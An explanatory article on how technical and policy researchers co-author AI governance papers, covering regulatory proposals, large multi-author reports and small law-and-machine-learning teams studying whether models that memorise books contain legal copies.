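# Co-authorship of AI Governance Papers by Technical and Policy Researchers

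## What these papers are and who writes them

Research on AI governance is about how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Machine learning researchers and engineers write much of its best-known literature together with lawyers, economists, political scientists and think-tank analysts. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) sets out a plan for regulating the most capable AI models. Its 24 authors worked for AI companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab), universities, think tanks such as the Brookings Institution, and the law firm Akin Gump.

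They wrote about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They gave three reasons why rules for particular sectors, such as medicine or policing, would not be enough. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, even after release. Developers cannot reliably stop users from getting round a model's safeguards. Models also spread. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

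The plan had three parts. Experts and other interested parties would write safety standards; developers would register with regulators and report to them, with protection for whistleblowers; and some authority would enforce the standards, perhaps by fining offenders or by requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. Under the first standards the authors proposed, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and base the release decision on the risk found. It would then repeat a lighter assessment at intervals, for example every three months. The authors conceded that such a regime could slow useful innovation, concentrate power in the licensed companies or fall under the influence of the industry it was meant to control.

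Neither side could easily have written this alone, because a rule needs a definition that a regulator or court can apply, and here the definition depends on technical facts. An appendix to the paper draws general requirements from legal scholarship. A definition should catch neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, easy to apply, understandable to non-experts, and able to accommodate technical progress. Since rules for frontier AI might cover development as well as release, a company must also be able to tell whether they apply to a planned model before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

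The simplest candidate was a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. A developer can calculate the figure in advance, its meaning is clear, and a company that spends about $100 million on computing can probably afford to comply. Its weaknesses are technical. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same amount of computation, so over time dangerous models could fall below a fixed threshold. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. To address the first problem, the authors suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. None of the options fully satisfied them, and they made no definite recommendation. The author note does not credit the appendix to anyone,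 so we can only infer who contributed what, but a lawyer seems unlikely to have supplied the facts about algorithms, or an engineer the tests for a good statutory definition.

The technical facts have also kept changing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that model-centred governance weakens as more progress comes from outside the base model. Such progress can come from extra computation while a model is answering, from software and tools built around it, or from restricted data. In one example, a new technique for using extra computation brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A threshold that counts only training computation would miss that gain. The 11 authors, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute),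 want to keep existing controls and add new ones on systems, companies, AI agents and cloud services.

### Technical authors, policy authors and technical AI governance

A technical author is a co-author whose training and contribution are in machine learning, computer science, engineering or mathematics. A policy author's are in law, economics, political science, public policy or government practice. Employers are a poor guide to which is which, and sorting by affiliation would misclassify two people who signed *Frontier AI Regulation*. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, signed as an employee of OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, listed four affiliations, including OpenAI and the Vector Institute, a centre for AI research.

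Technical AI governance is a field that both technical and policy researchers can write about. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. In a talk based on that paper, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) listed three uses for it: identifying where governance is needed, informing decision-makers, and helping to carry out their decisions. Mechanisms built into computer chips, which could help enforce a rule, are an example of the third use.

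Bucknall gave watermarking as an example of what happens without such work. Watermarking embeds a machine-readable signal in AI output so that others can recognise it. Policymakers took it up enthusiastically a few years ago, even though anyone can reword a text and nobody was certain that a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. Technical experts also need policymakers' expertise. For a compute threshold, as Bucknall described it, technical experts can propose which computation to count. Policymakers then see how many models each option would capture, decide that they want only a handful, and return the question to the technical experts. Joint authorship puts both groups on one paper, but it does not guarantee that this exchange takes place.

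### Five kinds of joint work

*Frontier AI Regulation* is a **regulatory proposal**, a paper that argues for particular rules and institutions. A recent example is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose 48 authors include staff of think tanks, model-testing organisations, law schools and an AI insurer. They want independent auditors with deep access to confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims, and they grade audits on four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level as the starting point for frontier AI generally, and say the companies closest to the state of the art should aim for the second level soon. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so the proposal is also a research programme.

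A **survey of open problems** collects unsolved questions for other researchers and their funders. Reuel and colleagues, with 33 authors on the 2025 version, arranged theirs in a grid. One axis lists what a government might want to govern: data, computing power, models and their deployment. The other lists what it might need to do about each, such as assess it, verify claims about it or translate a policy aim into a technical specification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 challenges for models whose weights anyone can download. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on how legal rules and methods of interpretation could guide the design of AI systems. Its 17 authors come from law, computer science and philosophy, and it includes a glossary of legal terms for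 readers from other disciplines.

A **report on mechanisms** describes practical ways to reach a goal its authors already share. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) aimed to let outsiders check what AI developers say about their own systems. Its 59 authors made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware, such as rewards for people who find biases and safety flaws, audit trails that record how a system was built, and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project. On third-party auditing, it only recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. Nearly six years later, the proposal for frontier AI auditing filled in much of the design for such audits.

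The **small-team law and machine learning article** is much smaller in scale and usually examines one concept that the two disciplines use differently. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, examined "memorization", a word central to the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. They defined a model as having memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They concluded that such a model is itself a "copy" under copyright law, but took no position on how courts should decide the pending cases.

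*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), also by a mixed team, rejects that conclusion. Its five authors come from computer science, law, engineering and mathematics. The paper argues that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and that extracting a text often takes prior knowledge of it. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages of the book. The paper adds that an encrypted file contains all the information in the original but is arguably not a copy if nobody holds the key. A German court, however, has adopted the view that a model can be a copy. The disagreement between the mixed teams shows that including both disciplines does not settle which technical facts should matter in law.

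A **government-commissioned report** is one that a public authority asks for. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, and it was delivered the following June. Two of its three leaders run computing institutes at Stanford and Berkeley; the third is a lawyer who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The report returns to the threshold problem of 2023 with a more general answer: thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and policymakers should be able to change what they measure as well as the number. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was a larger project, with guidance from more than 100 experts and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Both reports hold back more on policy than the papers that researchers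 organised for themselves. The California report argues neither for nor against any particular bill, and the international one makes no specific policy recommendations.

### Where the papers appear and how to read their author lists

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out as a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review. In peer review, other specialists assess a manuscript to help a journal or conference decide whether to accept it. The Centre for the Governance of AI also put the paper on its own website, as organisations often do with work of this kind. Goemans and colleagues label their preprint a position paper, which argues for a view or a course of action instead of reporting new results. Cooper and Grimmelmann chose a law review for their article, a legal journal usually edited by law students in the United States, and also posted it as a preprint.

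| Work | Year | Authors | Kinds of employer | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | 2020 | 59 | Technology companies, universities, think tanks | Preprint |
| Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 | 24 | AI companies, universities, think tanks, law firm | Preprint and institute website |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | 2025 (preprint 2024) | 2 | University, research centre | *Chicago-Kent Law Review* |
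| Reuel and colleagues | 2025 (preprint 2024) | 33 | Universities, think tanks, AI companies | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
| Bommasani and colleagues | 2025 | 23 | Universities, think tank | Report to California's governor |
| Brundage and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing* | 2026 | 48 | Testing organisations, universities, think tanks, insurer | Preprint |
| Kolt and colleagues | 2026 | 17 | Universities, law institute, think tank | Preprint, reviewed on the OpenReview website |
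| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | 93 | Universities, research institutes, think tanks, public bodies | UK government publication |

The numbers in the table are counts of names, and the people named can have done very different amounts of work. In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, and the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised it. The corresponding author gives a contact address and answers questions about the paper. A note of equal contribution means that the people it covers should not be ranked. Cooper and Grimmelmann use one, and so do Reuel and Bucknall, who chose the order of their names at random. Large policy papers often don't follow these conventions. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists its six main contributors alphabetically, then the other 18 in a second alphabetical list. Kevin Wolf of Akin Gump comes last because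 his surname begins with W.

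## How a paper with dozens of authors gets written

Few of the people named on a large governance paper worked on it from beginning to end. Usually a small core starts the project, finds specialists for the parts it cannot write itself, and edits what they send in. *Megapapers and How to Write Them* describes this work from the organiser's side. Brundage, first author of the reports on trustworthy AI development (2020) and frontier AI auditing (2026), wrote the essay while working on the second. Brundage defines a "megapaper" as a paper with roughly 20 or more authors from 15 or more institutions, ten or more disciplines, and at least two of four sectors: academia, civil society, industry and government.

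The essay is mostly advice. Some papers have appendices in which the organisers recorded how they produced the paper, and these are better evidence of what happens in practice. However, they leave out any problems the organisers did not notice or were unwilling to print.

### Convening

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues began as a search for useful work on trust in AI development. A white paper first listed several dimensions of trust, including third-party auditing, privacy-preserving machine learning and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that keep data confidential during processing. The organisers then invited experts in those dimensions to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The report, published a year later, covers all three topics.

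The white paper divided a broad question into specialisms, and these largely determined who was invited. A field it left out had nobody in the room to argue for it. The organisers later acknowledged that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that none were trans or non-binary. People of colour were also under-represented, especially women of colour, many of whom had relevant expertise. The organisers wished they had included more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, political views, philosophies and religions.

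Organisers also tend to invite people they know. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) came out of an earlier workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017. The workshop's two chairs came from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which studied large-scale risks. Of the 36 listed participants, 11 gave one of those two institutes as an affiliation. Ten of the 36 were also among the 35 people who met in San Francisco two years later.

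A project can also start from the literature. Reuel and Bucknall, the two leads of the survey of technical AI governance, searched two databases of academic papers for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and for governance or regulation. They found nothing, according to the survey's appendix on method. Relevant research did exist, since the finished survey cites a great deal of earlier work on its problems, but it lacked a common label. The leads dropped the word "technical" and read about the aims and difficulties of AI governance in general. They also looked for gaps between the aims of existing regulations and what current technology could do. This gave them a list of open problems and a draft of one axis of the survey's grid, the "capacities", or things a government might need to do.

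### The workshop

The 2018 report has the fullest record of a workshop. The first day in Oxford began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, which focused on risks that researchers had neglected. In the afternoon, participants split into groups to discuss areas of security and possible attacks, and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that somebody should write a research agenda. It also voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable, so that the authors would know what to focus on.

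That vote turned a day of discussion into a writing plan. It also gave a small group a large influence over the following year's work. The appendix does not include the result of the vote or the number of people who stayed for the second day.

The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear as long as they do not reveal who said it. This lets people from companies and governments speak more freely, but it also means the paper reports opinions without saying whose they are. For example, the report's list of research questions mentions substantial scepticism at the workshop about applying formal verification (proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended) to complex AI systems. Readers cannot tell whether the sceptics were specialists in verification or in something else, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to fund the research.

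Plans can also grow after the meeting. On its event page, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk promised a research agenda "over the coming months". A year after the workshop, a 100-page report appeared, with 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). The research agenda had become one part of it.

Reuel and Bucknall held a much smaller meeting, a focus group of five experts in AI and governance, to critique their draft list of capacities. The experts' comments, which drew on an earlier paper by Bommasani and colleagues, prompted the two leads to add the other axis, the "target" to which a capacity applies. This made the survey more useful because a list of capacities alone would have grouped checking what data a developer used to train a model with checking where a chip is, under "verification". These are different technical problems,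 and a researcher who can help with one may know nothing about the other.

### From participants to authors

Attending a workshop and writing the paper are separate commitments. Only 14 of the 35 workshop participants listed in the 2020 report became authors, and the other 45 authors are not on the workshop list. Of the five people who led the writing, only Brundage and Avin are on that list. After a first round of writing and editing, the leaders looked for people whose expertise complemented that of the original group. Someone who joins at that stage can correct or add a section, but probably finds it harder to question the paper's overall plan.

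O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguished authors from participants differently in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers ways to build checks into AI chips, such as a means of confirming which country a chip is in. The report has ten authors, and its acknowledgements list another ten people who contributed to the discussion but were "unable to take part in the writing", including Tim Fist, a co-author of the survey by Reuel and colleagues. For the 2020 report, taking part in the workshop or in later discussions was one of the contributions that could make someone an author.

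Brundage says people accept an invitation to write because a publication helps their career, because they want to lend credibility to a neglected subject, or because they want to start working with a particular person. Some join to steer the text towards conclusions they can agree with. Organisers approach people at different times because some want a say in the foundations, while others wait until the project has momentum. Brundage says each author should at least make a material contribution, which can be substantive comments on the text. Adding names for show demoralises the people who did the work.

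### Drafting in modules

In the 2020 report, specialists drafted the subsections on the mechanisms they knew. Each subsection opens with a problem, describes a mechanism that could help, and ends with a recommendation. The one on red teaming, for example, begins with how hard it is for developers to foresee how someone might exploit their systems. It then describes exercises in which a team plays the attacker, and recommends that developers run them and share what they learn. O'Gara and colleagues instead covered the same four topics for each of four chip mechanisms: earlier work, technical details, possible attacks, and open research questions.

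A shared plan lets many people write at once. An expert on secure chips can finish a section without knowing how auditors get paid, and an organiser can send that section to a reviewer who knows about chips. The danger is that the paper becomes what Brundage calls an "edited volume", a set of chapters without a shared argument. To prevent this, a core group should settle the structure and thesis early, and every section should have a named owner. A project manager makes the day-to-day decisions. One or two people in the core group regularly edit the whole text, and one or two take on the exhausting job of getting it finished.

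The core can also have too much control. If it decides everything, the paper is really the work of a few people with many names attached, and Brundage would not count it as a megapaper. The 2020 report seems to fall between too little control and too much. Its appendix calls the drafting "semi-modular", and the subsections changed substantially as authors and reviewers commented and as the framing shifted.

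The survey was divided into categories, which Reuel and Bucknall discussed one by one with their co-authors and outside experts, more than 30 people in all. In each interview they asked whether a category was distinct from the others, whether the set covered the field, and whether an open problem was missing. These discussions led them to clarify what they meant by "operationalization", their term for translating policy aims into technical specifications. Whenever they added a capacity, they searched the literature on it and consulted the experts again. The published paper still describes its capacities as "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive", and claims only that they capture the most important clusters of work.

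AI can now do some of this work. Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, recommended it for copy-editing, finding ambiguous phrases and suggesting references, but thought it could not yet replace conversations with experts. That judgment depends on how good the models are, and they have improved a great deal since. His other argument will hold for longer, which is that changing policy means changing people's minds, and a conclusion with many experts' names on it is more persuasive than a link to a chatbot's answer.

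### Review and a narrower subject

No single reviewer can judge every claim in a paper that runs from chip design to antitrust law. Brundage therefore considers formal peer review "probably a waste of time" for megapapers and wants serious informal review instead, with different people each checking one section thoroughly. Outside reviewers of the 2020 report likewise commented on particular portions for clarity and accuracy, and nobody formally reviewed the whole. Review by section catches errors of fact but is badly suited to finding a missing topic, because nobody is assigned to look for one.

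Reuel and colleagues combined informal and formal review. The leads collected early comments at a work-in-progress meeting hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the later version went through journal review. They also checked their taxonomy against eight earlier classifications of AI's risks and governance problems, and found that it covered every major problem that could have a technical component. They acknowledged that such checks are limited, because experts had defined the taxonomy and there was no ground truth to test it against. Many of the experts who refined it were also co-authors, so their approval is weak evidence that outsiders would divide the field in the same way.

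Review helped change the subject of the 2020 report from trust in AI development to verifiable claims. Even after recruiting more people, the authors lacked expertise on some aspects of trust, and reviewers' comments reinforced this. The team gradually narrowed the scope to "stay in our lane", as they put it. A verifiable claim is precise enough to be proved false and open to evidence. One example is a developer's promise to follow its stated rules on data use, which an outsider with suitable access could check.

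This made the report more reliable but less complete. Its introduction says that a developer's values, how far it involves affected communities in its decisions, and what recourse it offers to outsiders also affect whether it deserves trust. The report largely leaves these matters aside. Some of the groups missing from the workshop might have had the most to say about them, so their absence narrowed what the report covered. The authors wrote that they had concentrated on mechanisms they knew about and for which the workshop had identified next steps, and that they were uncertain which claims were most important to verify. The ten recommendations are therefore the ones this group was equipped to make, not a ranking of what matters most.

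### Agreement and release

Before publication, the organisers need to know what each author is willing to endorse. Brundage and colleagues admitted that, with so many authors and such a broad text, it was hard to make sure everyone fully supported everything as the drafts changed. They added some footnotes on process and attribution, and a note on the first page told readers not to assume that every author endorsed every part. Employers may also have to approve policy claims and recommendations, and Brundage's essay lists this approval among the topics for the core group's regular meetings.

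A survey can avoid much of this difficulty. Reuel and colleagues took no position on whether the governance proposals behind their open problems were desirable or would work. Some of the proposals' aims conflict. For example, wide access to AI systems can make them harder to keep secure. The survey includes technical problems from both sides, so supporters of wide access and of tight security can both sign it.

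The survey also had to reach two audiences. Its main readers are technical researchers, and a table near the beginning sorts the problems by the reader's background, such as machine learning theory, cryptography, mathematics or statistics. For example, it directs cryptographers to audits whose results others can verify, hardware engineers to chips that resist tampering, and statisticians to the prediction of future developments. Each section can be read on its own, and the subsections open with example research questions.

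An appendix contains a two-page brief for policymakers, which omits the research questions. It warns that current evaluations of AI systems lack robustness and validity, and that the proposed uses of hardware mechanisms are largely unproven. It recommends funding for the field, close collaboration between policymakers and technical experts, research inside government bodies, and more attention at international summits, but does not choose between competing regulations. The brief as a whole makes a case for the authors' own field, which people who work in or near it could easily agree on.

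Co-authors can adapt a paper for their own readers. The European think tank interface, where co-author Lisa Soder worked, published a summary of the paper by Reuel and colleagues that added the EU's AI Office to the bodies that should do their own technical research. Bucknall had already presented the paper at an event in July 2024, a week before its expected release, with some co-authors in the audience and a code on the screen that linked to an early copy. Brundage advises planning this stage early. He recommends launching with at least one blog post, preferably several coordinated ones, and having somebody look after the community that has formed around the paper afterwards.

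### Selection and hidden disagreement

The 2018 and 2020 reports each took about a year from workshop to publication, which is fast for papers with so many authors. They combined knowledge that usually stays within separate professions. Brundage argues that some subjects are too complex for a smaller team, and that when many people put so much work into a new subject, it signals to others that the subject deserves their time.

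The drawback is that the organisers' starting assumption is hard to change. O'Gara and colleagues state theirs early in their report: to be safe, large-scale AI computing must be governable, so that access to it can be controlled under shared rules. They take objections seriously, discussing surveillance, leaks of trade secrets and abuse of power by governments. They also recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which was built to let American agencies listen to calls and failed after widespread criticism. But they treat these objections as requirements for a better design, such as limiting monitoring to the most powerful chips. Someone who thought that governments should not monitor chips at all would have had to dispute the premise of the workshop, and such a person is less likely to be invited or to accept.

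The organisers of the 2020 report replied to this kind of criticism in advance. They wrote that they published their account of the process to be open about the voices and methods missing from it and to help others plan similar projects. They also recruited new authors and narrowed their claims. Disclosure helps readers discount the conclusions but cannot supply the arguments that absent people would have made. Recruitment solved only part of the problem. The appendix describes the new authors by their expertise, while most of the gaps it lists concern identity, income, geography and belief.

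Brundage sees a benefit in the same names recurring from one megapaper to the next, because the projects build close communities that go on exploring a subject together. The overlap also gives policymakers reason to be cautious when judging how widely experts agree, because two reports with dozens of names each are not independent samples of opinion if many of the same people helped to shape both. One alternative is to work through an institution with a much larger membership. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should take on the job of building scientific consensus. That would reduce the organisers' power over who is invited, but most of the people at such a conference are technical, so lawyers and economists might be missing instead.

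Disagreement among the authors is harder to see from outside. Specialists who write separate sections can each be content with their own and never have to settle their differences. Brundage's answer is to edit the whole paper repeatedly, which forces the core group to notice contradictions but may also hide them from readers. In an edited volume, two chapters can contradict each other under their authors' names, so a reader can see who holds which opinion. A well-edited megapaper reads as if one person wrote it, and unless the editors record a dispute in the text or a footnote, the reader cannot tell there was one.

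## How lawyers and machine learning researchers divide the work in small teams

In a small team, the lawyers and computer scientists have to settle between themselves what to measure and what the result means in law. Three copyright papers show how they can do this, all on whether a language model that has memorised a book contains a "copy" of it. Cooper, the computer scientist, wrote the first with Grimmelmann, the second in a team of nine that included the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, and the third with Lemley alone.

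If a model contains a copy of a book, then making the model or downloading it to another computer reproduces the book, even if nobody ever asks for the text. A court could then order the model destroyed, as courts have done with pirated DVDs.

### From a legal definition to a measurement

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work, directly or with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie*, which is a copy because a player can show the film. A computer drive with the film on it is also a copy, even in another file format and at a lower resolution. The test is what someone can get out of the object, so a model can count as a copy of a book even though nobody can point to the particular weights that hold it.

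This definition determined what the technical authors had to measure. Copyright protects particular works, so they had to test individual books. Infringement usually requires copying a substantial part of a work, so they also had to measure how much of each book the model held. Finally, they had to check that the text came from the model and not from the prompt. When Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, it did. It then repeated their own parody about a diner equally well, although the parody was almost certainly not in its training data. Repeating text from a prompt is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

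### The extraction test

Earlier studies mostly took random passages from the training data and reported what share of them a model could reproduce. By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested one book at a time and found that the same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

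They took a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the model the first 50 as a prompt. They then calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, moved ten characters further into the book, and repeated the process to the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

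p = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>50</sub>

If the model gave each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, their product, p, would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 tries. To reach that, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87%. The team could calculate p from a single pass through the model, which gives all 50 probabilities, instead of running the prompt 1,000 times.

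The team then checked the test for false positives. They ran it on Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. On Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one, a 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations fell at least twelve orders of magnitude below the threshold.

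The main experiments covered 200 books and 14 models. The team chose half the books at random and picked the others to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table covers the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. It gives the share of each book that lay within passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

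| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

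All three models had trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data does not mean that a model will memorise it.

The test behind these figures needs half of a book's text as prompts to obtain the other half, so it does not show that anyone could get a whole book out of a model. The team therefore tried something closer to what a court might care about. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, with its own output as the next prompt. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and gives the same result every time. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling,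 such as "Mom" for "Mum". The same procedure on *Sandman Slim* produced a different story.

### What the lawyers inferred

Cooper and colleagues chose the 0.1% threshold to avoid false positives and did not offer it as a legal standard. If someone needs thousands of prompts to get one passage, the practical risk to the author may be small, and the person writing the prompts may share responsibility for the copying. If a few words are enough to produce the book, the case against the developer is stronger.

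They concluded that some models may be copies or derivative works (works based on an earlier one, such as translations) of some books. Fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, might still protect those models. But the defence is harder for a developer who publishes the weights, since each download could count as distributing the book. Damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work.

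The results also create a problem for authors who want to sue as a group. Members of a class action must share common questions of fact and law, but here the main fact differs from book to book, even among books by the same author, so each book may need its own test. The paper does not address whether training on copyrighted books is lawful, and the experiments could not have answered that.

Cooper and Grimmelmann had held that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) later drew a narrower conclusion, predicting that American courts will find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. A court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. If thousands of attempts fail to produce a book, the model contains no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current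 methods can detect. The hard cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of tries, because if the model contains a copy of that one output, it is difficult to explain why it does not also contain copies of all the others.

Lemley and Cooper reached this view through legal materials that no experiment could have supplied. They noticed that, under the Copyright Act, a work is "fixed" only when its author has authorised the fixing. Read literally, this would mean that nothing could be an infringing copy, so the wording alone cannot settle the matter. They also compared models with other technologies. Microsoft Word can produce any novel if the user types in the whole text, whereas a file system can produce one from just a file name. The case that a machine held a copy is weaker when the user has to put in more of the work to get the rest out.

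The legal answer may still change with the technology. In 2025, a passage with a 0.1% probability of extraction seemed to require about 1,000 attempts. Later work by Cooper, Lemley and others showed that beam search can often recover such passages, word for word or nearly so, in one attempt. If the legal test is how easy extraction is, a better method can move a book from the hard cases to the easy ones without any change to the model.

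Haviv and colleagues illustrate their objection about prior knowledge by comparing extraction with reconstructing pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what someone saw, but a separate trained system fills in the gaps, and nobody would say the brain contained a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study produces the text itself.

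The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens, so prior knowledge of the text clearly helps. But longer prompts made no difference for the 2025 novel that was not in the training data, so a long prompt does not create the memorised text. That supports Lemley and Cooper on where the information is, but it does not settle whether the information should legally count as a copy. The two teams are closer on that question than they seem, since both give weight to how easily someone can retrieve the work.

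Courts are divided too. The German ruling that treated a model as a copy, in a case about song lyrics, faces an appeal, and an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The courts considered different models and different evidence, so the rulings do not show that either court misunderstood the technology.

### Who can check the work

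According to the 2025 paper, Cooper conceived the project, wrote the code, and designed and ran the experiments. Lemley and Amy Cyphert led the legal analysis with Cooper's support, and the three of them drafted the manuscript. The other six gave feedback, compiled data about the books, or provided computing power and access to Books3.

The legal authors could judge whether "share of this book extracted" was the quantity a court would need and whether the legal section claimed more than the results supported, but they probably could not have found a subtle bug in the code. Cooper, a computer scientist, worked on both halves, but that does not make Cooper an authority on class actions. Cooper and Lemley, the two corresponding authors, can therefore vouch for the whole text more convincingly together than either could alone. The team also published its code and per-book results, so other machine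 learning researchers can check the part the lawyers had to take on trust.

In other projects, one side finishes its part and hands it over. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks for testing AI models. Legal professionals designed or selected the tasks, and machine learning researchers ran 20 language models on them. In one task, the model reads a description of a piece of evidence and decides whether it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. A programmer can run this task without knowing the hearsay rule because the lawyers have supplied the right answers.

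Dividing the work this way lets a team test many models on many legal questions, but each side can miss the other's mistakes. If a lawyer has marked an answer wrongly, the programmer sees only a lower score. If a prompt is badly worded, a lawyer may blame the model for poor legal reasoning. For some tasks, someone with legal training also read the models' explanations after the programmers had done their work. This review can catch right answers reached for bad reasons, which a score alone would not reveal.

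Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, made the handover easier to inspect. The four authors have backgrounds in business, public policy, mathematics and computer science. Their tool scores AI policy proposals by how much they emphasise five aims, such as national security or civil and human rights. They based the written scoring criteria on the views of subject experts and used text analysis to help design and check them. A policy analyst can dispute a criterion without reading any code, and a programmer can test how consistently different language models apply it. The scores measure only emphasis, so a high score for safety does not mean the policy would make anyone safer.

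The proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) required both legal and technical knowledge. An outside researcher testing whether a model will help with something harmful usually has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of service. The company may then suspend the researcher's account or threaten to sue. The paper proposes that AI developers offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and a technical one, which protects such researchers from losing their accounts. Universities, for example, could vet applicants for the technical safe harbour.

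Researchers who test AI systems need both a promise that they will not be sued and protection from automated account closures, because a closed account stops their work and the fear of a lawsuit can deter it. In this case, the lawyer and the machine learning researcher can each check whether the other's part would work in practice. An experienced tester knows which prompts trigger a suspension, and the lawyer can tell whether the promise covers them.

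### One word with two meanings

Lawyers and machine learning researchers often use the same word differently without noticing. Lemley and Cooper say that terms such as "memorization", "compression" and "training" are used both as technical terms and as metaphors. To an information theorist, a model that predicts text well is a form of compression, because predictable text takes fewer bits to describe. Models store some of their training data, but a reader who thinks of a ZIP file may conclude that a model stores all of it and can unpack it at will, while one who rejects that comparison may conclude that it stores none. Legal terms such as "transformative" and "copy" have the same problem.

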